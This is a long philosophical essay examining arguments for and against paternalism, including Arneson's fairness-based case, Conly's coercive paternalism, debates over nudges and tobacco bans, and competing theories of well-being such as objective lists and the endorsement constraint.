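In *Paternalism and fairness in clinical research*, Jansen and Wall (2009) apply the argument to medical trials. They think some trials should not go ahead even if every volunteer gives informed consent, including trials of a treatment whose risks to the patients outweigh its likely benefits, and trials that offer volunteers no treatment and expose them to more than minimal risk. Loose rules suit people who can judge a trial for themselves, but some volunteers are rash, trust doctors too much, or cannot take in the information they need, and strict rules help them. Jansen and Wall add that nobody has a basic right to take part in research, so a restriction does not take away one of the most important liberties.

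The obvious objection is that a volunteer may fully understand the risk and accept it to help others. Jansen and Wall reply that regulators cannot write rules that treat altruists and poor choosers differently. They also say that some risks are wrong to accept even for altruistic reasons, because each person has a duty to respect herself. This duty is about as controversial as Arneson's duty not to waste one's life. A reader drawn to the appeal to fairness may be surprised that it relies on such a duty.

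In *Hard Paternalism, Fairness and Clinical Research* (2012), Edwards and Wilson suggest that regulators may be able to find out what a volunteer values when she agrees to take part, in which case they need not turn everyone away to protect poor choosers. They also think that the liberty to join a trial is sometimes important enough to outweigh equality, that a ban would have unwelcome effects on other clinical research, and that the idea of a "poor decision-maker" is much more problematic than Jansen and Wall allow. In *Reconsidering paternalism in clinical research* (2018), Jansen and Wall call the case for such restrictions presumptive and argue that neither altruism nor the need for early trials defeats it.

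### When is a bad outcome unfair?

Many people who care about equality think it is fair for someone to be worse off through her own choices. Paternalistic laws interfere with such choices, so it is not obvious that they prevent any unfairness. Jansen and Wall answer with the example of a society that permits gambling houses, knowing that gambling will ruin many of its members. They think this can be unfair to the gamblers even if the gamblers are responsible for what happens to them. Voigt replies that if the gamblers are responsible in the sense that matters for fairness, their losses are fair, and fairness gives no reason to close the gambling houses.

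She prefers Arneson's own answer. In 1989 he argued that, on any conception of fault, luck accounts for much of the difference between people who manage their lives well and people who don't. A gambler's choice may be voluntary enough by Feinberg's standard even if he isn't responsible for the poor judgment that led to it. Voigt thinks few real choices would pass the stricter tests of responsibility that some egalitarians use.

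This seems right, but it shows only that poor choosers have a claim to some kind of help. Society could teach them to choose better or compensate them when things go wrong, without overriding anyone's choices. Arneson's wording allows for this, since he says only that paternalism "remains in the running" as a response. But education often fails, and money does not restore a smoker's lungs. The case for a paternalistic ban is therefore strongest where the harm is permanent and gentler help has already failed.

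Voigt also points out that few options are bad for everyone. Some women continue a dangerous pregnancy because they very much want a biological child. A rule against taking that risk would not protect them from poor judgment. Voigt regards this as a limit on how governments can apply Arneson's argument, not as a flaw in the argument. In practice, though, a government that cannot tell which people an option harms may leave some of the people it means to help worse off.

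A cigarette tax can also favour richer people. Ruth might be able to afford it, while a poorer smoker who cannot manage to quit would lose money as well as health. Voigt suggests that banning tobacco may therefore be better for equality than taxing it, although people usually think of a tax as milder because it leaves smokers free to carry on. Payments to volunteers in early drug trials are also much more tempting to people who need the money than to the rich. In such cases a poor person may choose as skilfully as a rich one and still take the greater risk, because her alternatives are worse.

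### Does a rule for everyone avoid the insult?

An argument that sorts people into good and poor choosers can be accused of insulting the poor choosers, and Voigt thinks Arneson's argument is especially open to this objection. If Shiffrin is right that paternalism shows too little respect for a person's capacities, a paternalistic law might make people's lives more equal and still treat some of them as inferiors.

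Jansen and Wall reply that their rules apply to all potential volunteers and single nobody out. At most, they say, the rules express the idea that some unspecified people have poor judgment, which nearly everyone would accept. Voigt objects that a general rule affects people differently. People who never wanted the forbidden option will hardly notice the rule, while those who did want it will learn that lawmakers think such a choice shows poor judgment. If Parliament banned cigarettes for the sake of poor choosers, Ruth's sister would lose nothing, but Ruth might reasonably wonder whether Parliament considered her a poor chooser.

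Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, thinks the state usually shows people more respect by treating them alike. Quong had argued that this is disrespectful because it ignores people's particular situations, which a friend can at least take into account. When a legislature makes everyone wear a seat belt, it assumes that some people would otherwise be careless, but it doesn't identify them, so it gives their neighbours no reason to look down on them. If officials instead tested people's judgment and restricted only those who failed, the protection might be better targeted, but it would also mark those people out.

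Turner admits that a law may lose this advantage if people associate it with a particular group. He also thinks that paternalistic laws are more likely to reinforce contempt in societies that already have marked differences of class and wealth. This is awkward for Arneson, because poor choosers may most need help in such societies. Turner advises governments to show that they respect the people they govern, and says we should try to change contemptuous attitudes as well as the policies that encourage them.

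Doing nothing can be disrespectful too. The political theorist Hojlund, whom Pedersen cites, argues that standing by while people endanger their most important interests can show neglect and indifference. Someone who chooses badly and loses her savings may well feel more insulted by a government that knew what would happen and did nothing than by one that would have stopped her. But Ruth has not asked for help and does not think she needs it, so she would probably still prefer to be left alone.

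### How unequal is skill at choosing?

Sarah Conly, the other leading welfarist critic, does not divide people into good and bad choosers, because she holds that everyone is prone to the same sorts of error. If she is right, a paternalistic law protects us all from ourselves and need not insult anyone. But then it is harder to see antipaternalism as an ideology of the good choosers, since there would be few of them to benefit.

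*We are all behavioral, more or less* (Stango and Zinman 2023) tested a nationally representative panel for 17 biases in decision-making. Most people showed several of them, as Conly would expect. But people differed substantially, and someone who had one bias was more likely to have others, which suggests that some people are worse choosers in general. In an earlier study with Yoong (2018), Stango and Zinman found that people with more biases tended to be worse off financially, even after allowing for differences in cognitive ability, patience and attitudes to risk. This is a correlation, and financial trouble may make people choose worse.

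*The socioeconomic distribution of choice quality* (Handel, Kolstad and colleagues, 2024), a study of health insurance choices across the whole Dutch population, gives more direct support to Arneson's claim that people who choose badly cluster among the worse off. Dutch residents can lower their premium by accepting a higher deductible, the amount they pay for care before the insurer pays. This is a good deal for people likely to stay healthy. The researchers measured how much of the available benefit each person's choice captured. The best 5 percent of choosers had almost three times the household income of the worst 5 percent. People with more education and with training in quantitative fields also chose better, and education predicted choice quality better than income did.

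The same data also support Conly. According to the researchers' summary on the economics site VoxEU, very few people took the higher deductible, even among those who were predictably healthy. Most people who left the default chose well, but many who stayed with it did not. Mistakes were therefore common throughout the population, but more common among people with less money and education. An earlier version of the study, *The Social Determinants of Choice Quality* (2020), also found that colleagues, neighbours and relatives strongly influenced how well people chose. Since people do not choose their relatives, this fits Arneson's view that much of the skill of choosing well is unearned.

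Someone who chooses insurance badly may still choose friends or a career well. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) notes that researchers know less about whether the same people choose badly in several areas, even within personal finance. The fairness argument depends on poor choices adding up over a lifetime. If people are good at some decisions and bad at others, a ban on paternalism that protects a person in one part of her life may leave her worse off in another, and it becomes harder to say who the poor choosers are.

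Handel and colleagues also estimated that offering the higher deductible produced little overall gain, especially for people on low incomes, who tended to choose worse and to be in worse health. This is fairly close to the invented example, in which an option is useful mainly to people who choose well. But the researchers found that welfare could improve substantially with "smart defaults", which assign each person a suitable deductible unless she picks another. Poor choosers would then get, without a ban, much of the protection that Arneson wants for them.

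## Can forcing people to act on their own goals be respectful?

Arneson wants to protect poor choosers from options that good choosers can handle. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, thinks nearly everyone needs such protection. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, make people save more for retirement and limit how much debt they can take on. She would leave this to the state, and in a reply to critics, also called *Against Autonomy* (2014), she declines to support private paternalists such as Ruth's sister. She argues that these laws would get people what they already want rather than impose anyone else's values. This makes her a means paternalist, someone who would correct how people pursue their goals but not the goals themselves.

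Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People make systematic mistakes about how to reach their own goals, and some of these mistakes do them grave and lasting harm.
2. Information and willpower often fail to correct the mistakes.
3. A nudge leaves the harmful option open, so some people will still take it by mistake.
4. Removing the option prevents the mistake, and so serves these people's own goals better than information or a nudge would.
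5. The state may remove an option whenever people gain more from its removal than they lose.
6. So the state may remove some harmful options, even from competent adults who know the facts.

The moral argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. Philosophers have tried to separate permissible from impermissible paternalism by asking whether the person is competent, whether she is informed, or whether the harm is immediate. Conly finds that these are all differences of degree, and concludes that costs and benefits are "the only determinant of acceptability". The costs include enforcement and resentment, so a law that drove people crazy would not be worth having, however healthy it made them. She puts no area of life off limits in principle, though she expects the costs to rule out laws about whom to marry or what career to follow.

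Conly gives no independent weight to the right to choose. Someone who thinks Ruth has a strong right to choose could therefore accept the first four premises and still oppose a ban on cigarettes, because they would want the benefits to outweigh both the costs and that right.

### Why knowing better is not enough

Conly takes her evidence from psychology and behavioural economics. People are more willing to have an operation with a 20 percent chance of success than one with an 80 percent chance of failure. They know that about half of marriages end in divorce, but hardly anyone getting married thinks their own risk is that high. Conly's best example is retirement saving, because almost everyone wants enough to live on in old age. Employees tend to stay in a pension plan if their company enrols them and lets them opt out, but they tend not to join if they have to sign up, apparently because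 they never get round to it.

Telling people about their biases does not help much. The same mental shortcuts often serve them well. If Fred eats a red mushroom and collapses, for example, it is sensible to avoid red mushrooms without further research. People also cannot rely on feeling sure, since they feel surer of whatever is familiar and whatever those around them believe. They can learn some things from experience, but a smoker who learns the risks from a lung cancer diagnosis learns them too late to prevent the disease.

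Conly thinks that even weakness of will is largely a failure to take in what one knows. She says that even the keenest smoker could refrain if she knew that finishing this cigarette would kill her. The example is ingenious but proves less than Conly wants, because certain death is a much better reason to put out a cigarette than a tiny increase in the risk of cancer. A smoker who would stop in the first case but not the second may have fully taken in the facts in both.

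Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, defends some paternalistic policies but warns that how common these biases are, and even whether they exist, is controversial. The pension example is fairly safe from this doubt because it depends only on people procrastinating.

### Why not just nudge?

Changing the default solves the problem in the pension example and leaves everyone free to opt out, which might seem to favour nudges. Conly nevertheless says that this approach, which Thaler and Sunstein call libertarian paternalism, gives us "the worst of both worlds". Leaving people alone treats them as able to run their own lives, though many come to harm, and a ban keeps them from harm by overruling them. In her view, a nudge neither respects people properly nor reliably protects them. It exploits their laziness or inattention, so it does not treat them as rational. It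 also fails to protect those with strong cravings, who will still get the pork rinds from the bottom shelf.

Conly argues that liberals who reject bans as disrespectful should not find nudges any more respectful, though she herself has no moral objection to the manipulation nudges involve. But people can ignore a nudge once they notice it, while they still have to obey a ban, so although a nudge may have both faults, it has less of each.

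Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, writes that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, although he allows that very strong evidence might justify a ban. Conly thinks that many people who ignore a nudge just have stronger cravings or wilder ideas, such as turning down a pension plan to buy more lottery tickets. Letting them ignore it, she thinks, leaves them to suffer for their mistakes. Who is right probably depends on the nudge. In the Dutch insurance study, most people who left the default chose well. Cigarettes probably fit Sunstein's view less well, because they are addictive.

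By Conly's own test, a nudge will sometimes be better than a ban. Suppose that 80 out of 100 smokers would each gain 10 points of welfare by quitting, judged by their own goals, and the other 20 would each lose 15. A ban that stopped all of them from smoking would produce a net gain of 500 (800 minus 300), before subtracting the cost of enforcement. A nudge that got 60 of the 80, and none of the 20, to quit would produce a gain of 600. If it got only 40 to quit, the gain would be 400, and the ban might be better. Conly therefore cannot dismiss all nudges. She needs evidence about each one, including how many people would be worse off if they quit.

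### Antifreeze and cigarettes

Conly imagines a man about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She tells him what it is, but he refuses to believe her. She would grab his arm anyway, and she thinks that letting him drink it because it was his decision would be cruel and not at all respectful. Her thesis is that many everyday situations are essentially like this one.

Feinberg would also grab the man's arm, since someone who thinks he is drinking Gatorade has not chosen to drink poison. The example helps Conly only if smokers are like this man, and Ruth does not seem to be. He would put the glass down if he believed the warning, but Ruth keeps smoking even though she believes it. Conly replies that there is more than one way of knowing something. She says smokers "kinda" know the dangers, because they can recite the facts but irrationally underestimate how far the facts apply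 to them.

This must be true of many smokers, but they are hard to tell apart from Ruth. If carrying on with a dangerous activity proved that a person had not grasped the danger, nobody, mountaineers included, could knowingly accept a serious risk. We would need separate evidence of error, such as Ruth putting her own chance of lung cancer absurdly low. Conly cites studies showing that people are too optimistic about accidents and illness, but these describe people in general and don't show whether Ruth is an exception.

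The example of prescription medicines supports Conly's argument better than the antifreeze example does. A patient may have read everything about her symptoms and feel certain which drug she needs, but the law still makes her see a doctor first. There is no emergency, and nobody has kept the facts from her. Most people accept this requirement because they doubt that she can use the facts well. However, the doctor examines her and can prescribe the drug if it suits her, whereas Ruth would have no similar way to get cigarettes.

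Conly may also be a softer paternalist than she supposes. Feinberg counts a choice as less voluntary when it rests on faulty reasoning, so a soft paternalist could support some of her laws. She calls her position hard because the people she would restrict know the facts and are responsible for their actions by ordinary standards. But she would welcome agreement, and writes that if everyone turned out to share her view, we could get on with drafting the legislation.

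### Is an accurate estimate an insult?

Conly rejects the charge that paternalism insults people, arguing that an accurate estimate of someone's abilities is not an insult. It is insulting to assume that women can't balance their chequebooks, because they can, but not to assume that an ordinary person can't do quantum mechanics. A true remark can still be insulting if it is malicious, as when a passer-by shouts "You are fat!", but a doctor who kindly suggests losing weight insults nobody. If we are all bad at weighing distant risks, a law that allows for this is based on an accurate view of us and isn't meant to hurt us. Conly compares people who take offence to the emperor in "The Emperor's New Clothes", who would have kept his money and his dignity if he had admitted that he couldn't see the clothes.

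The doctor, however, only gives advice, and the patient came to her for it. If she let herself into his kitchen and emptied the fridge, her estimate of his self-control would be just as accurate and her motives just as kind, but he would have much more to complain about. So accuracy and kindness are not enough to make an act respectful. Cornell would look instead at what the act expresses. Conly could reply that the patient is really complaining about trespass, but she would still have to answer the claim that what he eats is his decision.

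Conly responds to that claim with an analogy. The law stops your neighbour from hitting you over the head when your music annoys him, and nobody thinks this disrespects him, although he is competent and knows what he wants. It also taxes him for things that benefit only you. Conly asks why, if the state may restrict him for your sake, it may not also restrict you for your own sake, since you would at least benefit from the restriction.

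Conly borrows an example from Thomson to show that it is easier to justify a cost to someone who also receives the benefit. A tree has crushed an unconscious patient, and only cutting off her leg will save her life. Surgeons may do this, but they may not save her by cutting off the leg of another unconscious patient, who would get nothing in return. But Conly adds that Thomson, like most people, thinks the surgeons must respect a refusal if the patient is awake. Her life is worth just as much to her when she is awake, but she can now decide for herself, which is what Feinberg and Darwall think important.

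They could similarly say that the neighbour has no authority over your head, so stopping him protects your control of your own body, while stopping you takes some of that control away. Conly fairly says that a right to decide what happens to oneself needs an argument, but her analogy gives no reason to deny that the right exists.

Her argument is stronger when she points out that the law sometimes overrules consent. The law lets you agree to be dropped in a tank of water to raise money for charity, but not to be severely beaten for money. She says the difference is the degree of harm. An antipaternalist has to oppose the rule against beatings or justify it on other grounds, perhaps the danger to public order.

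### Who would make the rules?

Conly concedes that paternalism, unlike ordinary law, involves doubting people's judgment about their own interests. Suppose a town wants to build an access road where someone's house stands. A judge can accept what the owner says about how much the house matters to her and what the town says about how badly it needs the road, and doubt only their views about which matters more. The paternalist goes further, and so seems to rank one adult above another, which is what Shiffrin and Quong object to.

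Conly answers that the doubting doesn't require a superior class of people. She regards these errors as a general human failing that depends on the situation, and sees no evidence that educated or intelligent people are less prone to them. In Thaler and Sunstein's terms, the planner who decides at home what food to buy and the doer who stands hungry in front of the bakery counter are the same person at different times. Conly wants people to make rules while they are in the planner's position, and wants voters to be able to remove the rule-makers if the rules are bad.

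The Dutch study counts against part of this answer, since people with more education made better insurance choices. But Conly doesn't need everyone to have the failing equally, only for legislators to have it too, so that only being elected entitles them to make rules for others.

A more awkward problem is that a law makes the planner and the doer different people. A legislator who bans cigarettes doesn't feel Ruth's craving, but he also may not know what she gets out of smoking on her balcony. He has temptations of his own, such as campaign donations and tax revenue. Ruth is also a planner herself, and on a calm morning, when she isn't smoking, she still thinks that smoking is worth it.

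### What happened to smoking

Conly's main evidence that gentler methods fail is that about 20 percent of American adults still smoked despite warnings, lessons in school and high prices. She gave the same figure for high school students and thought it had stopped falling. Both rates have since dropped substantially without a ban on cigarettes. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 11.5 percent of adults smoked in 2021 and about 2 percent of high school students did in 2023.

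This does not show that information works by itself. Governments also taxed cigarettes, raised the minimum age for buying them and prohibited smoking in many indoor places, and Conly could fairly call some of that coercion. Many people also took up e-cigarettes, which about 10 percent of high school students were using in 2023. But she had argued that nothing short of a ban would be effective enough, and smoking fell by nearly half in about a decade without one. The case for a ban now depends on how much faster smoking would fall with one than it is falling already.

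One adult in nine is still tens of millions of people. Some may be the smokers who find it hardest to stop and therefore most need a ban. Others may be like Ruth and not want to stop. Conly's argument depends on how many there are of each, which we can't learn from the overall rate.

Conly thinks it "a good bet" that most smokers wish they didn't smoke. Hausman points out that smoking can be very bad for people's health on average and still be the right choice for a particular person, if the pleasure outweighs the risk. He doubts that policy makers can ever discover anyone's "true" preferences, and thinks they have to rely on common sense, such as the assumption that health usually matters more than sweets. That is a reasonable basis for putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria, where a man who has just lost his job can still get chocolate cake at the back, but a weaker basis for removing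 the cake. Hausman's doubts also make it less clear that a ban would serve people's own goals, and *Coercive paternalism and back-door perfectionism* (2014) argues that Conly drifts towards telling people how to live.

Some governments have considered a generational ban, which forbids tobacco sales to anyone born after a certain date. New Zealand's parliament passed one in 2022 and repealed it in 2024, before it had stopped any sales. The British government introduced a bill in 2024 to cover everyone born from 2009 onwards. Such a ban reduces one of the largest burdens in Conly's calculation, because nobody who is already addicted has to give up. Ruth, at forty, could keep her cigarettes, but if she had been born after the cutoff, she would never be allowed to buy any, even at seventy and however carefully she had thought about it.

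### Punishment, liberty and health

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin criticized Conly's book in a review and returned to it in *Against autonomy response* (2014). One of his objections concerns punishment. The state may condemn a reckless driver and make an example of him because he endangers other people, but a motorcyclist without a helmet endangers himself. Dworkin doubts that the state should condemn anyone for imprudence, and notes that climbing Mount Everest is also imprudent.

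Conly anticipates some of this. She counts the suffering of people who are punished against a law, and would rather stop companies from making cigarettes than pursue smokers. Dworkin agrees that this is an improvement. But a manufacturer could then go to prison for selling people something they want, and the state would have to justify this to him by saying that his customers are not very good at making decisions. Dworkin suggests that justice may require everyone to obey laws that promote welfare efficiently. He also recognizes that his objection rules out only punishment, so the state could still tax cigarettes or require cars that won't start until the driver has fastened her seat belt.

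Dworkin also objects to how Conly treats liberty. She accepts that people may want freedom for its own sake, and argues that the state can sometimes give people more of it in the long run by restricting them now. Dworkin replies that this assumes the only way to value liberty is to promote it, by bringing about as much of it as possible. One can also honor it, by not interfering with other people's liberty oneself. He adds that few of her examples increase anyone's liberty, since smaller sodas make people healthier, not freer. This last point weakens her case less, because she wants to serve all of a person's goals, and liberty is only one of them.

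Health is only one of people's goals, and Dworkin lists people who put something else first, such as a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion and a cancer patient who turns down chemotherapy so that she can still have children. Conly could leave these people alone, because they are giving up health for something they care about more and are not confused about how to achieve their goals.

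But we also let competent patients refuse treatment when they are making a mistake by their own standards, and Dworkin doesn't see how a consequentialist can justify such an absolute right. Suppose a woman refuses an operation only because the surgeon told her the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. Conly's test permits operating on her by force if that would do more good than harm. Conly could reply that forced operations would frighten other people away from hospitals. This may well rule out forced operations in practice, but it is a strange reason to give the woman, since it makes her right to refuse depend on how other patients would react.

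For Dworkin, the dispute is partly about what sort of people we want to be. Just as we think badly informed citizens should be able to vote, he thinks people who are bad at making prudent decisions should usually be able to decide for themselves. The comparison has limits, because one foolish vote rarely harms the voter, but one foolish decision about money or health can ruin her.

### Where Arneson and Conly part

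Arneson agrees with Conly that the state may sometimes coerce competent adults for their own good, but he allows them more freedom to choose badly. In the abstract of *Nudge and Shove* (2015), reproduced in the reading list *Ethics of Behavioural Science Policy* (2016), he proposes that each person has a prerogative, up to a point, to act in ways that are less than best for her. Beyond that point, what she wants may be so bad for her that interfering is no longer even presumptively wrong.

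Conly recognizes no such prerogative. Her test would permit a ban on chocolate cake if the ban did slightly more good than harm, counting all its effects. Arneson could say that eating a slice of cake falls within a person's prerogative and that the small gain is no reason to interfere.

On graver matters the positions reverse, and Arneson's view permits more interference than Conly's. Arneson would stop the young man who wants to die over a passing disappointment, even if death is what he really wants. Conly, as a means paternalist, can justify stopping him only if he is making a mistake in how he pursues his own goals. He already knows that he would get over the disappointment. She might say that, like smokers who know about cancer, he hasn't fully taken this in, and in most real cases she would be right. But if he has and still prefers to die, it is hard to see what mistake her law would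 correct.

Arneson would need to know how much Ruth stands to lose by smoking before he could say whether her prerogative covers it. Conly would need to know both this and whether smoking is a mistake by Ruth's own standards.

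## Whose idea of a good life decides what counts as harm?

Arneson and Conly each need a theory of what is good for Ruth to work out how much she loses by smoking. Conly's theory is based on what Ruth wants, while Arneson uses an objective list of goods, so he could conclude that she is harming herself in a case where Conly sees no harm. Arneson used to hold a view much closer to Conly's.

### Why Arneson gave up on preferences

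Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, took welfare to be the satisfaction of a person's preferences, weighted by how much each matters to her. He counted only preferences about her own advantage that she would have after thinking calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. Ruth's wish to smoke would count if she still had it after thinking this way.

Arneson made an allowance for tastes that will not change. Suppose a friend likes cheap thrills and would choose to prefer poetry if she could change her tastes without effort or loss, but she never will change them. He wrote that the birthday present that would do her the most good is probably a bottle of jug wine rather than a volume of Shelley. On this theory, a paternalist has to work with people roughly as they are.

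Arneson rejected theories of this kind ten years later, in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction* (1999). Xian and Mao attribute this change to three difficulties (*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, 2026).

People with few options often learn to want little. The economist Amartya Sen described a landless labourer who thinks only about his next meal and a subjugated housewife who longs for a little individuality. If welfare is getting what one wants, such people may be doing well once they get the little they want. Arneson hoped at first that information and calm thought would revive their ambitions, but he came to see that the damage could be permanent. Someone crushed by injustice might reflect perfectly and still want almost nothing, and Arneson would then have had to call her meagre life a good one.

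People can also be wrong about what is good for them. The political philosopher John Rawls imagined a very talented man whose only desire is to count blades of grass. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, he has the best life he could have. Arneson thinks the man may be entitled to live this way and still be mistaken in thinking it is good for him. The example will not persuade everyone, since the man may have no false beliefs except perhaps about his own good, which is the point in dispute. Still, Heathwood, who defends desire theories, reports that quite a few philosophers regard defective desires as a decisive objection to theories that base a person's good on what that person actually wants.

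The remaining difficulty is that many desires have nothing to do with one's own good. In an example of Derek Parfit's, I meet a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal, and I strongly want him to recover. He does, but I never find out, and my life seems no better for it. Counting only desires about one's own life doesn't help, because a soldier's desire to die for his comrades is also about his own life. We also can't let each person pick out the desires that concern her own good, because she would need some other idea of her good to do so.

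This seems the weakest of Arneson's reasons. Heathwood argues in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* that even the simplest desire theory, in the right form, can allow for self-sacrifice. Arneson admits that he has only made the problem smaller, since achieving one's important aims is plausibly a good on an objective list, and someone then has to say which aims count. The crushed person is much harder for a desire theorist to explain.

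Arneson now accepts an objective-list theory. In *Description of Research*, a summary of his work, he suggests that the list includes enjoyment, achievement, knowledge, and relationships of love and friendship. Because enjoyment is on the list, Ruth's enjoyment of her cigarettes counts in full. He does not mention health, which may matter chiefly because a person needs it to go on having the other goods. He also admits that how to weigh these goods against one another is a big question. A paternalist can hardly avoid it, because a ban on cigarettes takes away some enjoyment now in return for more of all these goods later.

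### Can a thing be good for you if you think it worthless?

Some philosophers accept that there are objective goods but hold that these benefit a person only if she values them, a condition called the endorsement constraint. Its best-known defenders are Will Kymlicka and Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who reviewed Conly's book). Kymlicka writes that "no life goes better by being led from the outside" by values the person does not endorse. Dworkin gives the example of a misanthrope whose life is not improved by other people's love if he thinks it is worthless.

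If this is right, an antipaternalist can answer the welfarist without arguing that respect outweighs welfare, because forcing people into a life they see no value in would not raise their welfare. As Sládeček explains in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (2021), Dworkin bases this on a view about living well rather than on disagreement about what is good. Dworkin thinks that part of living well is responding skilfully to one's circumstances, and that other people spoil this when they remove the bad options in advance.

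But the constraint protects people less than one might expect. Nearly everyone who leaves off a seat belt values staying alive, and Ruth values her lungs, so a seat belt law or a ban on cigarettes could still give them something they endorse. The constraint is much more useful against compulsory opera, which people may not value. Arneson points out that the constraint is also satisfied when people come to value what others pushed them into. Sládeček replies that someone whose relatives nag her into a career and a family may be glad of both without thinking her easy-going years were worthless.

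Arneson's counterexample is a woman called Samantha, who has written an excellent poem. She denies that it adds anything to her life, because she has accepted "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory" without thinking about it. Arneson says the poem makes her life better anyway, though he grants that taking pride in it would make her life better still. He finds it unreasonable that a bad theory she has never examined could cancel the value of what she has done.

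One could reply that the poem makes the world better but doesn't benefit Samantha. Arneson asks us to compare two lives that are alike except that one contains the poem, and expects most people to think the life with the poem is better for the person living it. But they may only admire that life more. Kafka was unhappy with much of his work, and we don't infer that the work was bad, but its quality doesn't settle how much good it did him.

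Arneson's second version is harder to explain away. Samantha also loves someone who loves her, but she is a Stoic who believes that emotional attachment makes a life worse. She neither endorses the relationship nor wants it, and her contentment comes from other things. A defender of the endorsement constraint has to say that the relationship does her no good at all, which is difficult to believe.

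This Samantha is also hard to believe in. Loving someone normally involves wanting to be with him and minding when he is ill. If she has none of these feelings, it is not clear that she loves him. If she has them, she values the relationship in a way, whatever her philosophy. So the example works well against Dworkin, who requires a person to judge that a thing has value, but less well against someone who requires only some favourable attitude.

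The philosopher Thomas Hurka proposes a weaker constraint, on which a good can have some value without endorsement but needs endorsement to have its full value. Neither Samantha is a counterexample to this. But it does little to help antipaternalists, because a good that loses half its value when forced on someone may still be worth forcing on her.

Arneson's view has become harder to accept since he introduced the example of Samantha. In 1999 he considered the worry that a person could have every good on the list and still be miserable. According to Xian and Mao, he answered that a correct list would probably require a minimum of subjective satisfaction for a life to count as good overall. He is now inclined to favour a "bare" list with no such minimum. On that view, a life with hardly any enjoyment could still be good if it had enough achievement and knowledge, and a paternalist might in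 principle push someone into such a life for her own good.

### A veto for considered rejection

Arneson does not want paternalists to go nearly that far. He thinks autonomy is itself on the list, so a person loses something whenever others interfere. He also worries about blunt laws and the stigma of being treated as a poor chooser. Xian and Mao argue that he cannot justify this restraint with an objective list alone. Arneson defines autonomy as pursuing and achieving goals that one has adopted after reflective scrutiny. They think that giving it so much weight makes welfare depend partly on the person's own attitudes, which he had just denied are necessary for welfare. They also think he needs the person's point of view to explain why life is precious to the disappointed young man but may not be to someone with a painful terminal illness.

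Neither argument shows that Arneson is inconsistent. Enjoyment depends on a person's attitudes at least as much as autonomy does, and it has always been on his list of goods. He denies only that every good depends on a person's attitude to it. He can therefore say that autonomy requires Ruth to reflect on her goals, while friendship is good for her whatever she thinks of it. The terminally ill patient has few good things ahead of her and a great deal of pain, and a doctor could see that without adopting her view of life. Xian and Mao are right that autonomy, as one good among several, can never set a fixed limit to paternalism, but Arneson spent much of his argument against Feinberg denying that such a limit exists.

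Their own proposal, conditional objectivism, could still be correct. On this view, an item on the list improves a person's life only if she would not rationally reject it on reflection. It is still good for her if she is indifferent to it, or if she sees its value but is too lazy to pursue it. Only her considered judgment that it has no value for her can cancel its value, and only if that judgment does not rest on false information, distorted thinking, adapted preferences or unexamined prejudice.

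This deals well with the first Samantha, who has never examined her theory. Xian and Mao contrast her with someone who knows what the nuclear family offers, thinks about it sincerely, and concludes that it has no significance for her. A government that believed intimate relationships were good for everyone could not justify pushing her into a nuclear family on that ground alone. This seems right, but Arneson could agree. The woman rejects only one form of intimacy, and a household that does not suit her is unlikely to give her much of it.

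Suppose instead that Samantha studies aesthetics for ten years and ends up with the same silly theory. Xian and Mao say that a rejection is rational if the person reached it in the right way, whether or not her reasons are correct. By this test, her rejection is now rational, so her poem no longer does her any good. They had agreed with Arneson that this verdict is unreasonable, and her ten years of study do little to make it more reasonable.

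Xian and Mao seem drawn to this themselves. They say that the Stoic Samantha's rejection of love is irrational because it rests on a mistaken philosophical belief. But many people have become Stoics after more reflection than most of us give to anything, and a test of procedure should not disqualify them for reaching a mistaken conclusion. If Xian and Mao disqualify them anyway, they are judging them by someone else's idea of a good life. Adapted preferences raise the same difficulty. Distinguishing a woman who has learned to want little through hardship from one who is simply modest in her wants may require a view about what each of them ought to want.

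Letting people veto goods they consider worthless also fails to cover most of the choices that paternalists interfere with. Ruth has never said that health is worthless to her, and a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion would usually like to live. Both accept that these are goods but rank something else above them. Xian and Mao could extend the veto to cover a person's considered ranking of goods. But then a thoughtful person could overrule the list whenever it mattered, and Xian and Mao's view would again be close to Arneson's 1989 view.

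### Going by what people want

Conly avoids these problems by defining welfare without a list, as the greatest possible fulfilment of a person's own ends. She contrasts her paternalism with perfectionism, which she defines as a government trying to make people live objectively valuable lives instead of the lives they want.

Conly knows her view has awkward results. She describes a man who lies stoned in his basement watching bad sitcoms while a computer program gives his trust fund to charity. He is happy and does some good, yet many people feel that his life is seriously lacking. Conly thinks the alternatives are worse. Aristotle held that the best life was one of theoretical reasoning, which few people have wanted, and replacing reasoning with love or art would leave out somebody else. She also compares St Jerome with a man who spends his evenings frantically searching dating sites. Both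 might live alone and study, but Conly thinks their lives differ because Jerome had chosen his solitude and was committed to it.

This counts more against a one-item list than against Arneson's. Jerome could do very well on knowledge and achievement without much company, and Arneson's theory doesn't require everyone to have the same mixture of goods.

Conly's practical arguments are better. People disagree about what belongs on the list, so a government that enforced a list would probably enforce some mistakes. Many goods are also impossible to force on anyone. The state could take people to a museum and lecture them on Titian and Tintoretto, but it could not make them care. Conly says she would love a compulsory national hour of reading George Eliot, and she takes this as a warning about how easily people mistake their tastes for objective values. She admits that health is different, since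 the state can make a person healthier even if that person hates it. Most of the laws she proposes concern health and money, where this argument has little force.

Conly's view also faces Arneson's old problem. If a woman wants only what a hard life has taught her to expect, and pursues it sensibly, then on Conly's view she has made no error to correct.

The philosopher Jonathan Pugh charges that Conly drifts towards telling people how to live. He accepts that she does not impose alien values, but argues that she may impose an alien weighting of the values people already have. Ruth values both health and pleasure, and a legislature that bans cigarettes decides for her how to weigh one against the other. Pugh concedes that coercion might be justified when someone endangers her health only because of a cognitive error. But he warns against defining cognitive error so broadly that every choice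 to risk one's health counts as one.

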